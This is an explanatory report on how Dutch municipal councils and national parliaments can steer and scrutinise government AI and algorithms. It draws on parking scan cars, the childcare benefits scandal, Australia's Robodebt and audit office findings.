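# Democratic supervision of government AI, from national parliaments to municipal councils

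## What is democratic supervision of government AI, and who carries it out?

Democratic supervision of government AI means that elected representatives direct and check the AI systems that public bodies use. These representatives may sit in a national parliament or a municipal council. Much of this supervision is local because municipalities run many of the systems. Dutch municipalities use AI to prevent fraud in the population register, communicate with residents who speak no Dutch, offer early help to people in debt and check parked cars. In 2024, nearly three quarters of the algorithms in the Dutch national algorithm register came from municipalities.

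That count comes from *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2024), a half-yearly report on AI risks by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. Since January 2023 the authority has also coordinated the supervision of algorithms across sectors. In the report, it says that representatives at every level, from the national parliament to the municipal council, must be able to steer and check an AI system in every phase of its development, deployment and evaluation. A council does not meet this standard if it approves funding for a system and then hears nothing more about it, or if it first learns of a system when something has gone wrong.

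The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, follows the OECD and the EU AI Act in defining an AI system as software that infers from its input how to produce output, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that affects the physical or digital surroundings. Whether the output counts as advice or as a decision often depends on the setting. Software in a car that detects another vehicle may warn the driver or brake by itself, and it is an AI system either way. The authority reads the definition broadly, so that it covers simple static models as well as complex ones that learn, and a model that programmers built by hand can qualify. The definition excludes ordinary software in which people have laid down every rule. The border between a simple model and ordinary software is not very sharp, and representatives would be unwise to let much depend on it.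 In *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI*, a February 2025 paper for the Dutch Senate, the authority called for compulsory audits of risky algorithms even where they do not meet the definition.

### The three phases of a parking scan car

The scan car is an everyday example. An employee drives a car with cameras through the streets, and software reads the number plates of parked cars and looks them up in a national register of parking rights. If the driver has paid or holds a permit, the system deletes the data. If it finds no parking right, it forwards the plate and the photographs to a person, who decides whether to impose a fine (strictly, an additional tax assessment). According to one supplier, a scan car checks 1,200 cars an hour. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), at least forty Dutch municipalities use scan cars,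 whose estimated 250 to 375 million scans a year lead to 3 to 5 million fines.

Development is the earliest phase, and for scan cars it consists mostly of purchasing. The municipality decides what it wants the system for and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. It then writes a list of requirements, invites suppliers to bid, assesses how the system may affect people's rights, tests it and trains the staff. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens read several of these lists and found that municipalities paid too little attention to concerns other than effective enforcement, such as privacy or access for disabled drivers. The list is also where the municipality sets out what the supplier must report later. If it doesn't ask for error figures at this point, it may have trouble getting them once the cars are on the road.

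During deployment, when the system is in use, the municipality should log what it does, people should check its output, and those affected should be able to see that a system was involved and report mistakes. Mistakes can pile up quickly. Drivers used to find a parking ticket under the windscreen wiper the same day, but scan-car fines arrive by post, and the car may pass several more times before the first one is delivered. One resident reported a new number plate to the municipality, which failed to store it properly, and the resident then received nine wrongful fines and a wheel clamp.

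In the evaluation phase, the municipality asks whether the system does what it was meant to do, and whether to keep, change or withdraw it. The choice of measure matters because municipalities often mistake the high accuracy of number-plate recognition for the accuracy of the whole process. The authority gives an example in which only 0.2% of 370 million scans a year wrongly lead to a fine. That makes some 750,000 wrongful fines, or about 15% of all fines imposed. It estimates that more than 10% of scan-car fines nationwide are wrong.

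Evaluation leads back to development, because governments tend to give new tasks to systems that have proved useful. In September 2025, Rotterdam began a trial in which scan cars also detect cars on the pavement. Another municipality wanted its scan car to find broken street lamps, which would have required cameras that point upwards and might film people in their flats. The authority wants a new risk analysis for every added function. Each added function is also a new democratic choice, because a council that agreed to the use of scan cars for collecting parking tax has not agreed to their other uses.

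### The democratic control cycle

The authority describes supervision as a loop, the democratic control cycle. First, the representatives set the terms by deciding whether the executive may use AI for a given task and, if so, how. The executive draws up its AI policy within those terms and carries it out. It then accounts to the representatives for what it has done, and it should do so early and unprompted. Meanwhile, outside bodies investigate the systems independently and report what they find. The representatives use the executive's account and these findings to judge its use of AI and adjust the terms.

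In a Dutch municipality, the council sets the terms on which the municipal executive (the mayor and aldermen) acts, and the executive reports to the council. Three kinds of outsider investigate. The local audit office (*rekenkamer*) examines whether municipal policy is effective, efficient and lawful. The ombudsman helps residents with complaints against the municipality and has extensive powers to investigate them. Local media question the executive in public and can put a subject on the political agenda. The findings of all three change policy only when somebody with power over the executive acts on them, which in this scheme is the council's job.

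The authority presents the cycle as an ideal, and practice falls short of it. Three quarters of the 27 councillors who answered its survey agreed that algorithms and AI do not really come up in the council.

Two municipal decisions illustrate how a council can formally set the terms for a technology without deciding much about how it is used. In its privacy protocol for scan cars, Gemeente Groningen (2023) derived the executive's authority to use the cars from national law and the municipal parking bylaw. The executive of Gemeente Zaanstad (2020) based its decision on scan vehicles partly on a 2017 parking bylaw and a 2020 parking-tax bylaw. Councils pass bylaws, so both executives formally acted within terms their councils had set. But a bylaw that makes drivers pay for parking need not cover cameras, error rates or who looks at the photographs. If the council sets no further terms, the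 executive and its supplier decide these matters.

### What a council can do, and how other assemblies differ

Dutch law gives a council several instruments. It can pass binding bylaws that, within the limits of national law, set conditions on what the executive does. It adopts the budget, so it can refuse to fund a system. It also has a say in how much money the watchdogs (the audit office, the ombudsman and the local broadcaster) receive. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that this creates a dilemma, because in a tight municipal budget every euro for scrutiny comes out of services that benefit residents directly.

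The council can pass a motion to state what it wants. A motion is not legally binding on the executive, but an alderman who ignores one risks dismissal by the council. The council cannot dismiss the mayor, whom the Crown appoints. Councillors can also ask oral and written questions, and the executive must by law give the council the information it needs for its work. The council's strongest instrument, which it rarely uses, is the inquiry, in which a committee of councillors can summon members of the executive and officials to testify under oath.

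A national parliament has instruments comparable to a council's, and it can also make the laws under which all public bodies work, which no council can do. But it is further removed from local systems. In April 2026, the authority published its scan-car study, and the press reported it the same day, for instance in DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026). A member of the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2026), cited a newspaper report of that date in written questions to the government, asking among other things whether such a high error rate calls for a compulsory human check beforehand. In this national example of the control cycle, the regulator and the press did the investigating. The government that had to answer can propose a change in the law, but it does not run any municipal scan cars. A council can put its questions directly to the people who hold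 the contract.

Other countries separate the council from the executive differently than the Netherlands does. In most English councils, the leader and cabinet are themselves councillors, whereas a Dutch alderman may not sit on the council. In England, committees of councillors outside the cabinet scrutinise its work, and their members often belong to the same party as the people they question. These committees can ask the cabinet to reconsider a decision but cannot overturn it. In the United States, the structure depends largely on the city's charter. Some cities have a separately elected mayor who heads the executive, and in others the council appoints a professional manager. American councils legislate by ordinance, and some have used this power to require council approval before a city department acquires surveillance technology.

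### Accountability as the test

An assembly may have all these powers and still hold nobody to account. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) offers a definition of accountability narrow enough to tell the difference. It describes a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In a municipality, the executive is the actor and the council is the forum.

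In the case of scan cars, the executive provides information by telling the council how many fines it imposed and how many it withdrew after objections. Debate requires that councillors can then ask why the reviewers work only from photographs, and can say that they find the answer inadequate. The consequence may be an amended bylaw, no money for the next contract, or an alderman's departure.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include consequences, and some consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens includes consequences because, if no sanction is possible, the actor is merely providing information without commitment. The possibility is enough, even if the forum punishes nobody. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" partly because ombudsmen often obtain redress for people without having formal sanctions. The consequences can also come from a different body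 than the one that found the fault. Audit offices and ombudsmen can expose mismanagement and propose improvements, but they usually cannot enforce them and depend on a parliament to put pressure on the minister. In a municipality, the council has that role, so a critical audit report that the council doesn't read merely provides information.

Transparency therefore differs from accountability. Open government provides information that a forum can use, but, as Bovens argues, it does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. For example, anyone may consult a public register of algorithms, but no particular person or body has to.

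Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", the difficulty for an outsider of finding out who contributed what to a decision. This problem is acute with scan cars. Of the nine municipalities for which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens lists the arrangements, six had outsourced the parking checks, the collection of fines, the handling of objections and the computer systems, and the main contractor often brings in further suppliers. The law partly resolves this by treating each fine as the municipality's own decision. A council can therefore question the executive without first working out which contractor did what, although the executive may have to work that out to answer.

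Bovens's three elements test only scrutiny, because accountability in his sense comes after the fact. He separates it from control, which includes orders, budgets and rules given in advance. Setting the terms is control of this kind, so the test does not show whether the council decided anything before the cars began to drive. The authority's standard requires both scrutiny and setting the terms. Bovens notes that the two influence each other. An executive that expects hard questions will often adjust its plans beforehand, and a forum that dislikes what it hears can narrow the mandate for the next time.

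### Regulators, courts and the official at the screen

Regulators, courts and reviewing officials also check government AI, but their work differs from democratic supervision. A regulator applies rules that others have made. In its *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete* (2026), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the executive of Delft over its processing of personal data in an analysis of the local Islamic community. Although the case did not concern AI, it shows how a regulator investigates, finds a breach of the law and imposes a penalty. A regulator has no mandate to decide whether a lawful system is a good use of the town's money or something residents want. As the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens told the Senate, an organisation can also comply with the EU AI Act without any democratic control, because the Act does not specify how or when representatives take part.

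Courts likewise decide questions of law, and only when somebody brings a case. A driver who loses an objection to a scan-car fine can go to an administrative judge. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal once held in such a case that the city's use of scan cars did not violate the European right to respect for private life. The judgment settled that Amsterdam may use the cars, but councillors can still reasonably disagree about whether it should.

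Of the forms of control, residents are most likely to hear about the human check on a system's output. Rotterdam states in the national Algorithm Register, under *Parking control*, that an employee always checks the case when the scan finds no valid parking right. Maastricht describes a similar manual check in the register's *Parking enforcement using a mobile scanning vehicle*. The quality of such checks varies. In the authority's study, four municipalities had the images reviewed entirely remotely, three sent someone to the site in doubtful cases, and two always did. Reviewers may also trust the machine too readily, and a local broadcaster reported that they get through dozens of images a minute. Even a careful reviewer, who can spare a driver a fine after noticing a disabled parking card behind the windscreen, has no say in whether the municipality sends out scan cars at all or what else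 the cameras may look for.

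## Why are choices about a government AI system political?

The employee who reviews scan-car photographs has little left to decide, because the people who wrote the requirements and built the software already decided most of it. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) described the same shift in Dutch government agencies in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. They argued that computers had moved discretion, the freedom that a rule leaves to whoever applies it, from the officials who handle cases to the people who design the system. If they are right, part of the technical work on a system is policy-making, and a council that stays out of it leaves policy to people it cannot easily question.

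### From the counter to the design team

In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet citizens and decide their cases. The officials who once awarded Dutch student grants worked this way. They knew many of the applicants, sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing, and had great freedom in setting the amount. They could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car might conclude that the student needed no grant.

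Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the officer mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Around 2000, the agency was becoming a system-level bureaucracy, in which applicants enter their own data, software makes the decisions, and the key staff are those who design and link the systems.

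Officials also lost their discretion over speeding fines. A police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. From 1990, cameras and a central collection agency produced a fixed fine whatever the circumstances, and the law no longer allowed the reduction.

Somebody still has to decide what a vague word in the law means and which data count. The student-finance system, for example, applied a reading of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis therefore called the information system "essentially political in nature" and wanted parliament to be able to check and adjust the translation of its rules into code. In the two cases they studied, politicians had approved the money and the changes in the law, but there was never an explicit debate about the transformation.

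*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that data analysts had joined the software designers. The Dutch tax authority's computers decided about 90% of 11 million returns a year, and fraud-risk rules selected the rest for officials to examine. Officials still exercise judgement on these returns, but the rules determine which ones they see. This also matters for AI systems that only advise, because whoever writes a selection rule decides which residents attract attention. In the tax system and a similar one for child benefit, even IT experts could hardly trace the decision rules, which had grown over many years.

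The evidence for the shift is mixed. Zouridis and colleagues cite research showing that inspectors found ways to protect their discretion from the software, and other research concluding that discretion in automated agencies had been hidden rather than moved. They also limit their claim to large agencies that process many cases under detailed rules. A municipal welfare department only partly fits that description because it must also judge personal circumstances. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens told the Dutch Senate that algorithms, and through them their developers, increasingly determine how public bodies use their discretion in social services too.

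The older arrangement was not especially democratic either. No council could follow what a hundred case workers did, and no assembly had voted to pay girls less because they could sew. Automation removes the prejudices of individual officials from the decision, and a single written rule is in principle easier to debate than the habits of a hundred case workers. But somebody has to be able to explain the rule. An alderman can ask a case worker why she refused an application. If the rule is in a supplier's software, the alderman who answers to the council may never have seen it. Zouridis and colleagues point out that formal authority stays where it was, since ministers and senior managers must still approve each new system. Their approval is a weak check if they do not know which choices the system contains.

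### A threshold that statistics cannot set

In a hypothetical example, a municipality pays benefits to 10,000 people, 300 of whom have irregular claims. A risk-selection system gives each recipient a score, and the municipality investigates everyone who scores above a threshold. It can set this threshold low or high.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 1,000 | 300 |
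| Irregular claims found | 150 | 75 |
| Flagged people who did nothing wrong | 850 | 225 |
| Their share of all flagged people | 85% | 75% |
| Irregular claims missed | 150 | 225 |

The system beats chance at either threshold. An investigator who drew 1,000 names at random would expect to find 30 irregular claims, while the system finds 150 at the lower threshold. That is 75 more than it finds at the higher threshold, but it also leads to 625 more investigations of people who did nothing wrong, or about eight for each extra irregular claim.

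Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how bad a missed claim is compared with a needless investigation. If a needless investigation counts as 1 and a missed claim as *w*, the total harm is 850 + 150*w* at the lower threshold and 225 + 225*w* at the higher one. The lower threshold does less harm only if *w* is greater than 625/75, or about 8.3. The municipality could also switch the system off and miss all 300 claims, for a total harm of 300*w*, which is the best option if *w* is less than 3. All three options are therefore defensible, depending on *w*, and nobody can determine *w* by studying the model.

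Accuracy does not settle the choice of threshold either. Choosing by accuracy assumes that missing an irregular claim and investigating someone needlessly are equally bad (*w* = 1), which is itself a value judgement. The lower threshold classifies 90% of recipients correctly and the higher one 95.5%, but a municipality that flagged nobody would classify 97% correctly and find no irregular claims. If the municipality instead chooses a threshold because it has only enough investigators for 300 cases, the threshold depends on the budget, which the council adopts.

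How much a needless investigation burdens people also depends on what happens after the system flags them. Dordrecht used a model to predict which students aged 18 and over would leave school early. According to de Vries (2020), in *Algoritmes en lokale overheden*, a paper for the think tank of the political party D66, the city sent a warning letter to students in the lowest risk group and invited those at higher risk to an appointment. A school attendance officer visited those at the highest risk at home within a week. A wrong prediction therefore burdens a student more when it leads to a home visit than when it leads to a letter. Rotterdam and Amsterdam have faced similar choices about welfare claimants.

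### What Amsterdam's civil servants said

Some people who work on municipal AI also regard these choices as political. For *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues interviewed 17 civil servants in Amsterdam between May and September 2022. Ten worked in urban innovation and research, three in digital strategy, two in legal affairs, and two in traffic, public space and parking. Each interview included a video about an imaginary camera car that detects rubbish in the street. In the video, residents object to the car's mistakes and the city changes the system.

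Sixteen of the 17 touched on democratic control. Several pointed out that the executive has discretion over whether to use AI, and concluded that this decision, and the details of how a system carries out policy, should be political. They thought a council debate would improve accountability. They also saw a mismatch between knowledge and responsibility. Aldermen commission the systems and answer for them but often know too little to debate them properly with the council, while the builders know the systems but are not accountable to voters, especially if they work for an outside company.

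One interviewee distinguished three levels of rules. At the national level, the city must establish whether a project has a legal basis. At the local level, the city should ideally update its bylaws whenever it introduces a new AI system, so that the public can see what it is doing. At the project level, the rules concern how the particular system works, and the interviewee thought residents could usefully take part directly at this level.

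The scheme is helpful, but choices made after the bylaw is passed can still be political. The threshold in the invented example belongs to the project level because it concerns how the system works, yet it determines whether 225 or 850 people face a needless investigation. The parking bylaws behind the scan cars in Groningen and Zaanstad likewise left open most questions about how the system works.

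The interviewees described another gap, which opens after elections. Developers turn the political preferences of the day into working rules and then into code. When a new administration changes the policy, nobody routinely revises the rules and the software, so a system can keep applying the preferences of a majority that has lost its seats.

All 17 interviewees worked for the executive of one large city, and Alfrink and colleagues found many of them through earlier interviewees' recommendations. They had also just watched a video in favour of letting residents challenge AI. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of how common these opinions are among municipal staff. It is still of some interest that people who might have preferred less political involvement in their own work asked for more political debate about it.

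### Policy or operations?

Other officials disagree. For *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, a doctoral thesis at Delft, Nouws (2026) observed a consortium of 13 Dutch public organisations and interviewed people who worked on algorithmic systems at four. Several interviewees said that not every such system has a political side, and a common attitude was that these systems are simple automation. On this view, the system only carries out policy that the council has decided.

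There is a respectable argument for leaving the choice of AI tools to the executive. Dutch law separates the council from the executive so that the executive can govern, and choosing tools is part of governing. Councillors who help to choose a tool may find it awkward to criticise the results. They are also usually part-timers without technical training, and they may delay or block systems that would help residents. VNG's *AI, Algoritmen en Gemeenten* (2026), a position paper from the association of Dutch municipalities, describes how tight budgets and staff shortages push municipalities towards AI, and calls innovation with it desirable. If a council takes a year over each system, the delay hurts people who are waiting for a decision or for help with their debts.

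Rotterdam's policy framework, *Rotterdams Algoritmekader 2025-2028* (Versteeg, 2025), sets out general limits for AI for the council to adopt and leaves the practical details to officials. It gives two reasons for this division: the field changes quickly, and the council has already fixed the political choices in this framework and in a separate statement of values. For example, officials will write guidance on how to recognise and handle bias and send it to the council for information.

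The argument from speed is sound, since no council can keep up with every software update. The claim that the political choices are already fixed is harder to accept. A council that endorses equal treatment has not yet said which differences between groups of residents it will tolerate in a system's errors, and people who care about equal treatment disagree about that. Even VNG, for all its interest in innovation, remarks that AI usually raises ethical questions, whereas a new printer concerns only the facilities department and the IT staff. It wants the municipality's administrators to give a clear mandate, so that AI isn't adopted from an operational and IT perspective alone. Because that mandate would come from the administrators and not the council, VNG's position leaves the council's role open.

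The council must judge results, but this cannot replace decisions made in advance. In the invented example, the municipality would know about the 150 irregular claims it found and the 850 people it investigated whose claims were in order. It would not know about the 150 irregular claims it missed, because nobody investigated those people. To estimate that number, it would have to plan in advance to investigate a random sample. The council's verdict may also come too late to change much. Amsterdam's civil servants said that contracts with suppliers typically run for three years and that the city cannot impose new requirements until the next tender.

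Some evidence supports the worry that politicians will get in the way. Nouws found that they seldom steered the design of a system and mostly stepped in after an incident or a new law. Officials then began to make design choices with bad publicity in mind. This is a stronger argument against late involvement than against political involvement in general. The head of one data-science team told Nouws that clear limits would leave plenty of room for creativity, but that is one person's opinion. Some American cities require council approval in advance, and their experience is a better test of whether councils block useful systems.

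### Which choices belong to the council?

The Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies technology and society, wrote *Raad weten met digitalisering* (2020) for councillors and their clerks. The report gives the council an important role wherever digitalisation touches public interests, such as public services or the use of public space. That is true but too broad to show which work belongs to the council, because almost everything a municipality does touches a public interest. Rotterdam's framework sorts applications by risk and applies heavier safeguards to those that may greatly affect the city, its residents or its employees. This helps to decide which systems to look at first, but even a high-risk application involves hundreds of choices, most of no interest to a council.

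It seems better to divide individual choices between the council and the executive than to divide whole systems between them. A choice belongs to the council if people who agree on all the facts could still reasonably disagree about it and the difference between the options matters to residents. The executive can make the other choices if it can explain them afterwards.

By this criterion, the executive can choose the programming language and the server, but the council should decide the trade-off behind a threshold, though it need not pick the number. It could decide that the municipality may investigate at most four people needlessly for each irregular claim it finds. In the invented example, this would permit the higher threshold, which leads to three needless investigations per irregular claim found, and rule out the lower one, which leads to nearly six. Officials could then adjust the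 system within that limit without returning to the council each time. The council should also decide whether a flag leads to a letter or a visit, and whether existing cameras may be used for a new purpose. It should not decide individual residents' cases, because a benefit should not depend on a vote among politicians.

A system's subject matter alone is a poor guide to whether choices about it are political. Amsterdam uses an algorithm to plan efficient routes for its waste lorries, which the executive can normally do without consulting anyone. But the civil servants in the camera-car interviews said that people in affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often and so get better service. If the city sends crews where cameras detect rubbish, and not only where residents complain, different streets get cleaned first. Informed people can disagree about whether the city should do this,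 so the choice meets the criterion for being political.

The criterion works only if somebody notices that a choice meets it. Officials who regard a system as simple automation will not send its trade-offs to the council. Ethical assessments may not solve this, because they can leave the judgement with staff. A legal adviser told Nouws about being given the ethical questions in such an assessment and not feeling entitled to answer them. Bovens and Zouridis proposed a review, before new rules go into software, of what automation will involve and which policy choices it raises. A municipal executive could do the same for its council by listing the options officials considered, what each would mean for residents, and which one they prefer.

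## What can a national parliament do?

A municipal council depends on officials to list the choices a system contains. A national parliament is in a stronger position because it writes many of the rules that government software applies, and it can ask about the software before passing those rules. It can also appoint specialised committees, question ministers, pass motions, hold inquiries and act on the findings of a national audit office. Dutch and Australian politicians used most of these powers against two harmful systems and still needed years to establish the facts.

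### Testing a bill for the automation it implies

While a bill is before parliament, members can ask which decisions a computer will make under it, what data the computer will use, and when an official may depart from the result. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, urged the Senate to consider the risks of such automated decisions early, as part of its normal check that a bill is lawful and workable.

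The Dutch parliament did not test the law behind SyRI in this way. SyRI combined data from several public bodies to pick out people for fraud investigations, and municipalities were among those that could request its use. Both houses passed the law without a vote against it, although the government's own legal advisers had criticised the bill. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to respect for private life. One reason was that outsiders could not check how the system selected people, which any member could have asked about when parliament considered the bill six years earlier.

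Parliament can apply such a test only when there is a bill, and governments often introduce software under existing laws. Even when there is a bill, nobody may have designed the software yet, so the minister can honestly say that the details will come later. Parliament can then require in the law that the minister return with them. It is unclear how an impact assessment would fit into this process. In December 2023, senators of the liberal party D66 asked the government what role the Dutch human-rights assessment for algorithms should play when the two houses consider legislation on AI.

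### Specialised committees, questions and motions

The Dutch Senate keeps a file on "grip on algorithmic decision-making" by government. The Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024) shows the pace of one written exchange in that file. Two Senate committees discussed a report by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens on 14 November 2023, and senators from five parties sent questions to the state secretary on 6 December. The reply came more than four months later, on 11 April 2024. By then the Senate had set up a permanent committee on digitalisation, which took over the correspondence.

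Dutch senators from the PVV, a right-wing party, asked whether anyone could force a temporary stop to risky algorithms that municipalities and other bodies were already using. Senators from the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA asked whether every government decision that involves an algorithm should include a notice of this, as they said French decisions already did. They had asked this before and had received no substantive answer.

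The lower house has a digital affairs committee too. On 23 April 2025, it asked the government to respond to a report that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had published in February. The state secretary replied on 21 August in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). He said that central government bodies had agreed to register their high-risk systems by the end of the year, and that he was exploring whether to make registration compulsory. The agreement did not cover municipalities. In February 2026, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens still rated progress on registration as insufficient in its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). It had also lowered its rating of the rules and powers for supervising AI from "needs attention" to "insufficient progress".

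Questions like these get a minister to commit to something by a certain date, and members can hold the minister to it later, but the questions do not speed up the work. A specialised committee can at least keep asking, and its members learn the subject. But the systems are used in other fields, such as social security or policing, and a committee on digital affairs may make it easier for members in those fields to ignore the software. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore wants the digital committees to share their knowledge with the rest of parliament, and wants members and their parties to have technical support.

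Motions have a similar weakness. In April 2022, the lower house adopted one that asked the government to require public bodies to carry out an impact assessment before using algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. The closest thing to such a general duty is now in the EU AI Act and will not apply until December 2027.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether the parents were entitled to it. From 2013, it used a model trained on earlier cases to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. For part of that time, the model took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

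Parents did not come under suspicion only through the model. Fraud teams also treated every customer of a suspect childminding agency as a suspect. However they were selected, parents then faced an "all or nothing" reading of the law. If they could not show that they had paid a small part of the childcare costs, they had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. A more accurate model would have flagged fewer innocent parents, but officials would have treated those it flagged the same way.

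In 2014, officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used one agency. In March 2017, a lawyer at the tax authority advised that it had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them, but parliament did not learn of the advice until 2020. The national ombudsman published a critical report in August 2017. According to NL Times (2020), the later parliamentary inquiry found that Eric Wiebes, then responsible for the tax authority, had known since August 2017 about the group approach and its disproportionate consequences for parents.

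Members of parliament had to piece the story together. One of them said this took him three years of almost full-time work with another member and two journalists, using "every parliamentary instrument" and freedom of information requests (DutchNews.nl, 2021). Parliamentary questions are of little use when members have no way of knowing that the answers are wrong, and the inquiry found that parliament had continually received "late, incomplete and wrong information" (DutchNews.nl, 2020).

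The inquiry itself took less than half a year. Parliament installed a committee of eight members on 2 July 2020, and it heard witnesses under oath. Its chairman presented the findings on 17 December (Van Dam, 2020, *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*). Comparing the inquiry with the three years before makes it look a little better than it was, because the committee could build on what the two members and the journalists had already found. But the committee could also compel people to testify, which the two members could not.

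The highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in October 2019. On 15 January 2021, the cabinet resigned and sent parliament its response to the inquiry. The response, *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (Rijksoverheid, 2021), included a scheme that gave wronged parents a fixed €30,000. Families who had lost their benefits in 2014 therefore waited about five years for the legal rule to be corrected and almost seven for a general compensation scheme. *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) reported that victims were still complaining about delays three years later.

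The 2020 inquiry also blamed parliament, along with the cabinet, for the strict law that parliament had passed. In February 2024, a broader inquiry into how the government had fought fraud in social security and benefits came to a similar conclusion. The cabinet and parliament had fallen short, the agencies had acted unlawfully and the courts had failed to protect people, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*. DutchNews.nl reported in *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) that the committee also wanted members of parliament to have more support in making laws and checking how agencies apply them.

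The second committee's history is an argument for such support. Eight members took part in the hearings and drafted the conclusions. After an election, a new parliament took office on 6 December 2023, and only three of the eight were left to finish the report, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024). Permanent staff would keep some of the knowledge that is lost when politicians leave. They could also follow up on the recommendations, which the committee was poorly placed to do. When members asked whether the government was already carrying out any of them, the committee replied, in answers published by the House, that it had looked at the current situation only in outline.

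### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler software. It compared the annual income employers reported to the tax office with the income people reported every two weeks while on benefits. If the figures did not match and the person could not explain why, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

Averaging a year's income over 26 fortnights gives wrong figures for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the second half. Her average income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have earned that much in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. She then receives a demand to repay benefits she was entitled to, unless she can produce payslips that may be several years old. The software would probably not count as an AI system, because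 people had written every rule, yet the government used it to wrongly claim money from hundreds of thousands of people.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an independent inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that using averages in this way did not fit the law. The 2015 cabinet proposal nevertheless stated that no new legislation was necessary, and the government announced the scheme as a saving in that year's budget. Parliament therefore never had a bill to examine. If the government had followed this advice and asked for a change in the law, it would have had to explain the averaging to parliament first.

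The Australian Senate investigated once complaints began. In June 2017, one of its committees recommended suspending the scheme, but the government continued it. A second Senate inquiry began in 2019 and repeatedly asked for the legal advice, which ministers refused to hand over, saying that disclosure would harm the public interest. The ombudsman had not uncovered the full facts either, and the Royal Commission found that officials had misled his office about the advice in 2017.

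The scheme ended because of a court case. In November 2019, nearly five years after the first legal warning, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging had no proper legal basis, and it stopped relying on averages alone. In May 2020, it announced that it would repay A$721 million. The Royal Commission, which a new government set up in 2022, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in government services and a body to monitor and audit them. The government accepted its recommendations in full or in principle in November 2023.

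In both countries, somebody inside the government had described the central problem in writing years before parliament knew of it. Politicians could have acted on such a document without understanding the software, but they needed to know it existed. In these two cases, requiring governments to give parliament the legal basis for a system before it starts, along with any advice that casts doubt on it, would have helped more than training politicians in data science. Governments can reasonably object that lawyers will write less frankly if they expect parliament to read their advice. Having a small committee read the advice in confidence would partly meet that objection, but it would also limit what members could say in public.

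### What national audit offices find

A national audit office can examine AI systems across the whole government and give parliament independent information before a scandal occurs. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* gave the first overview of AI in Dutch central government. The Court asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or had used, what for, and whether they had weighed the risks. They reported 433 systems. The Court did not test each system itself, so the numbers depend on what the organisations knew and chose to report.

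Of the 433 systems, 167 were still experiments and the organisations had ended 141, which leaves about 125 in regular use. The police used the most, with 23, followed by the employee insurance agency UWV with 10. About two thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes, such as turning speech into text or removing names from documents, and did not directly affect citizens or businesses.

The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems. For 35% of the systems in use, they also didn't know whether the system met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set a goal beforehand. Without a goal, parliament cannot judge the result either. The organisations said that 82 of the 141 systems they had ended had worked as well as expected or better. Their reasons for ending systems included a lack of capacity to develop them further.

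The most important finding is that organisations judged most of their systems to carry minimal risk. This may be correct for a program that summarises internal documents, but organisations also have a reason to choose that label, because they make the assessment themselves and a high-risk system would bring them extra duties under EU law. Ewout Irrgang, the Court's vice-president, said that some form of oversight was needed so that parliament and the government could be confident about the riskier systems. The Court did not show that any organisation had deliberately chosen too low a category. To find that out, someone independent would have to reclassify a sample of the systems.

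Figures from the Dutch register are at least consistent with this concern. In February 2025, public bodies had labelled only 25 of the roughly 700 registered algorithms as high-risk AI. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens linked this low number to uncertainty about what counts as an AI system, so it may reflect confusion as well as self-interest.

An audit also helps members of parliament ask more precise questions. In 2022, the Court of Audit found that the police did not properly check their crime prediction system for bias and other risks. In the Senate's written exchange, PVV members cited this finding and asked what the police had done about it since.

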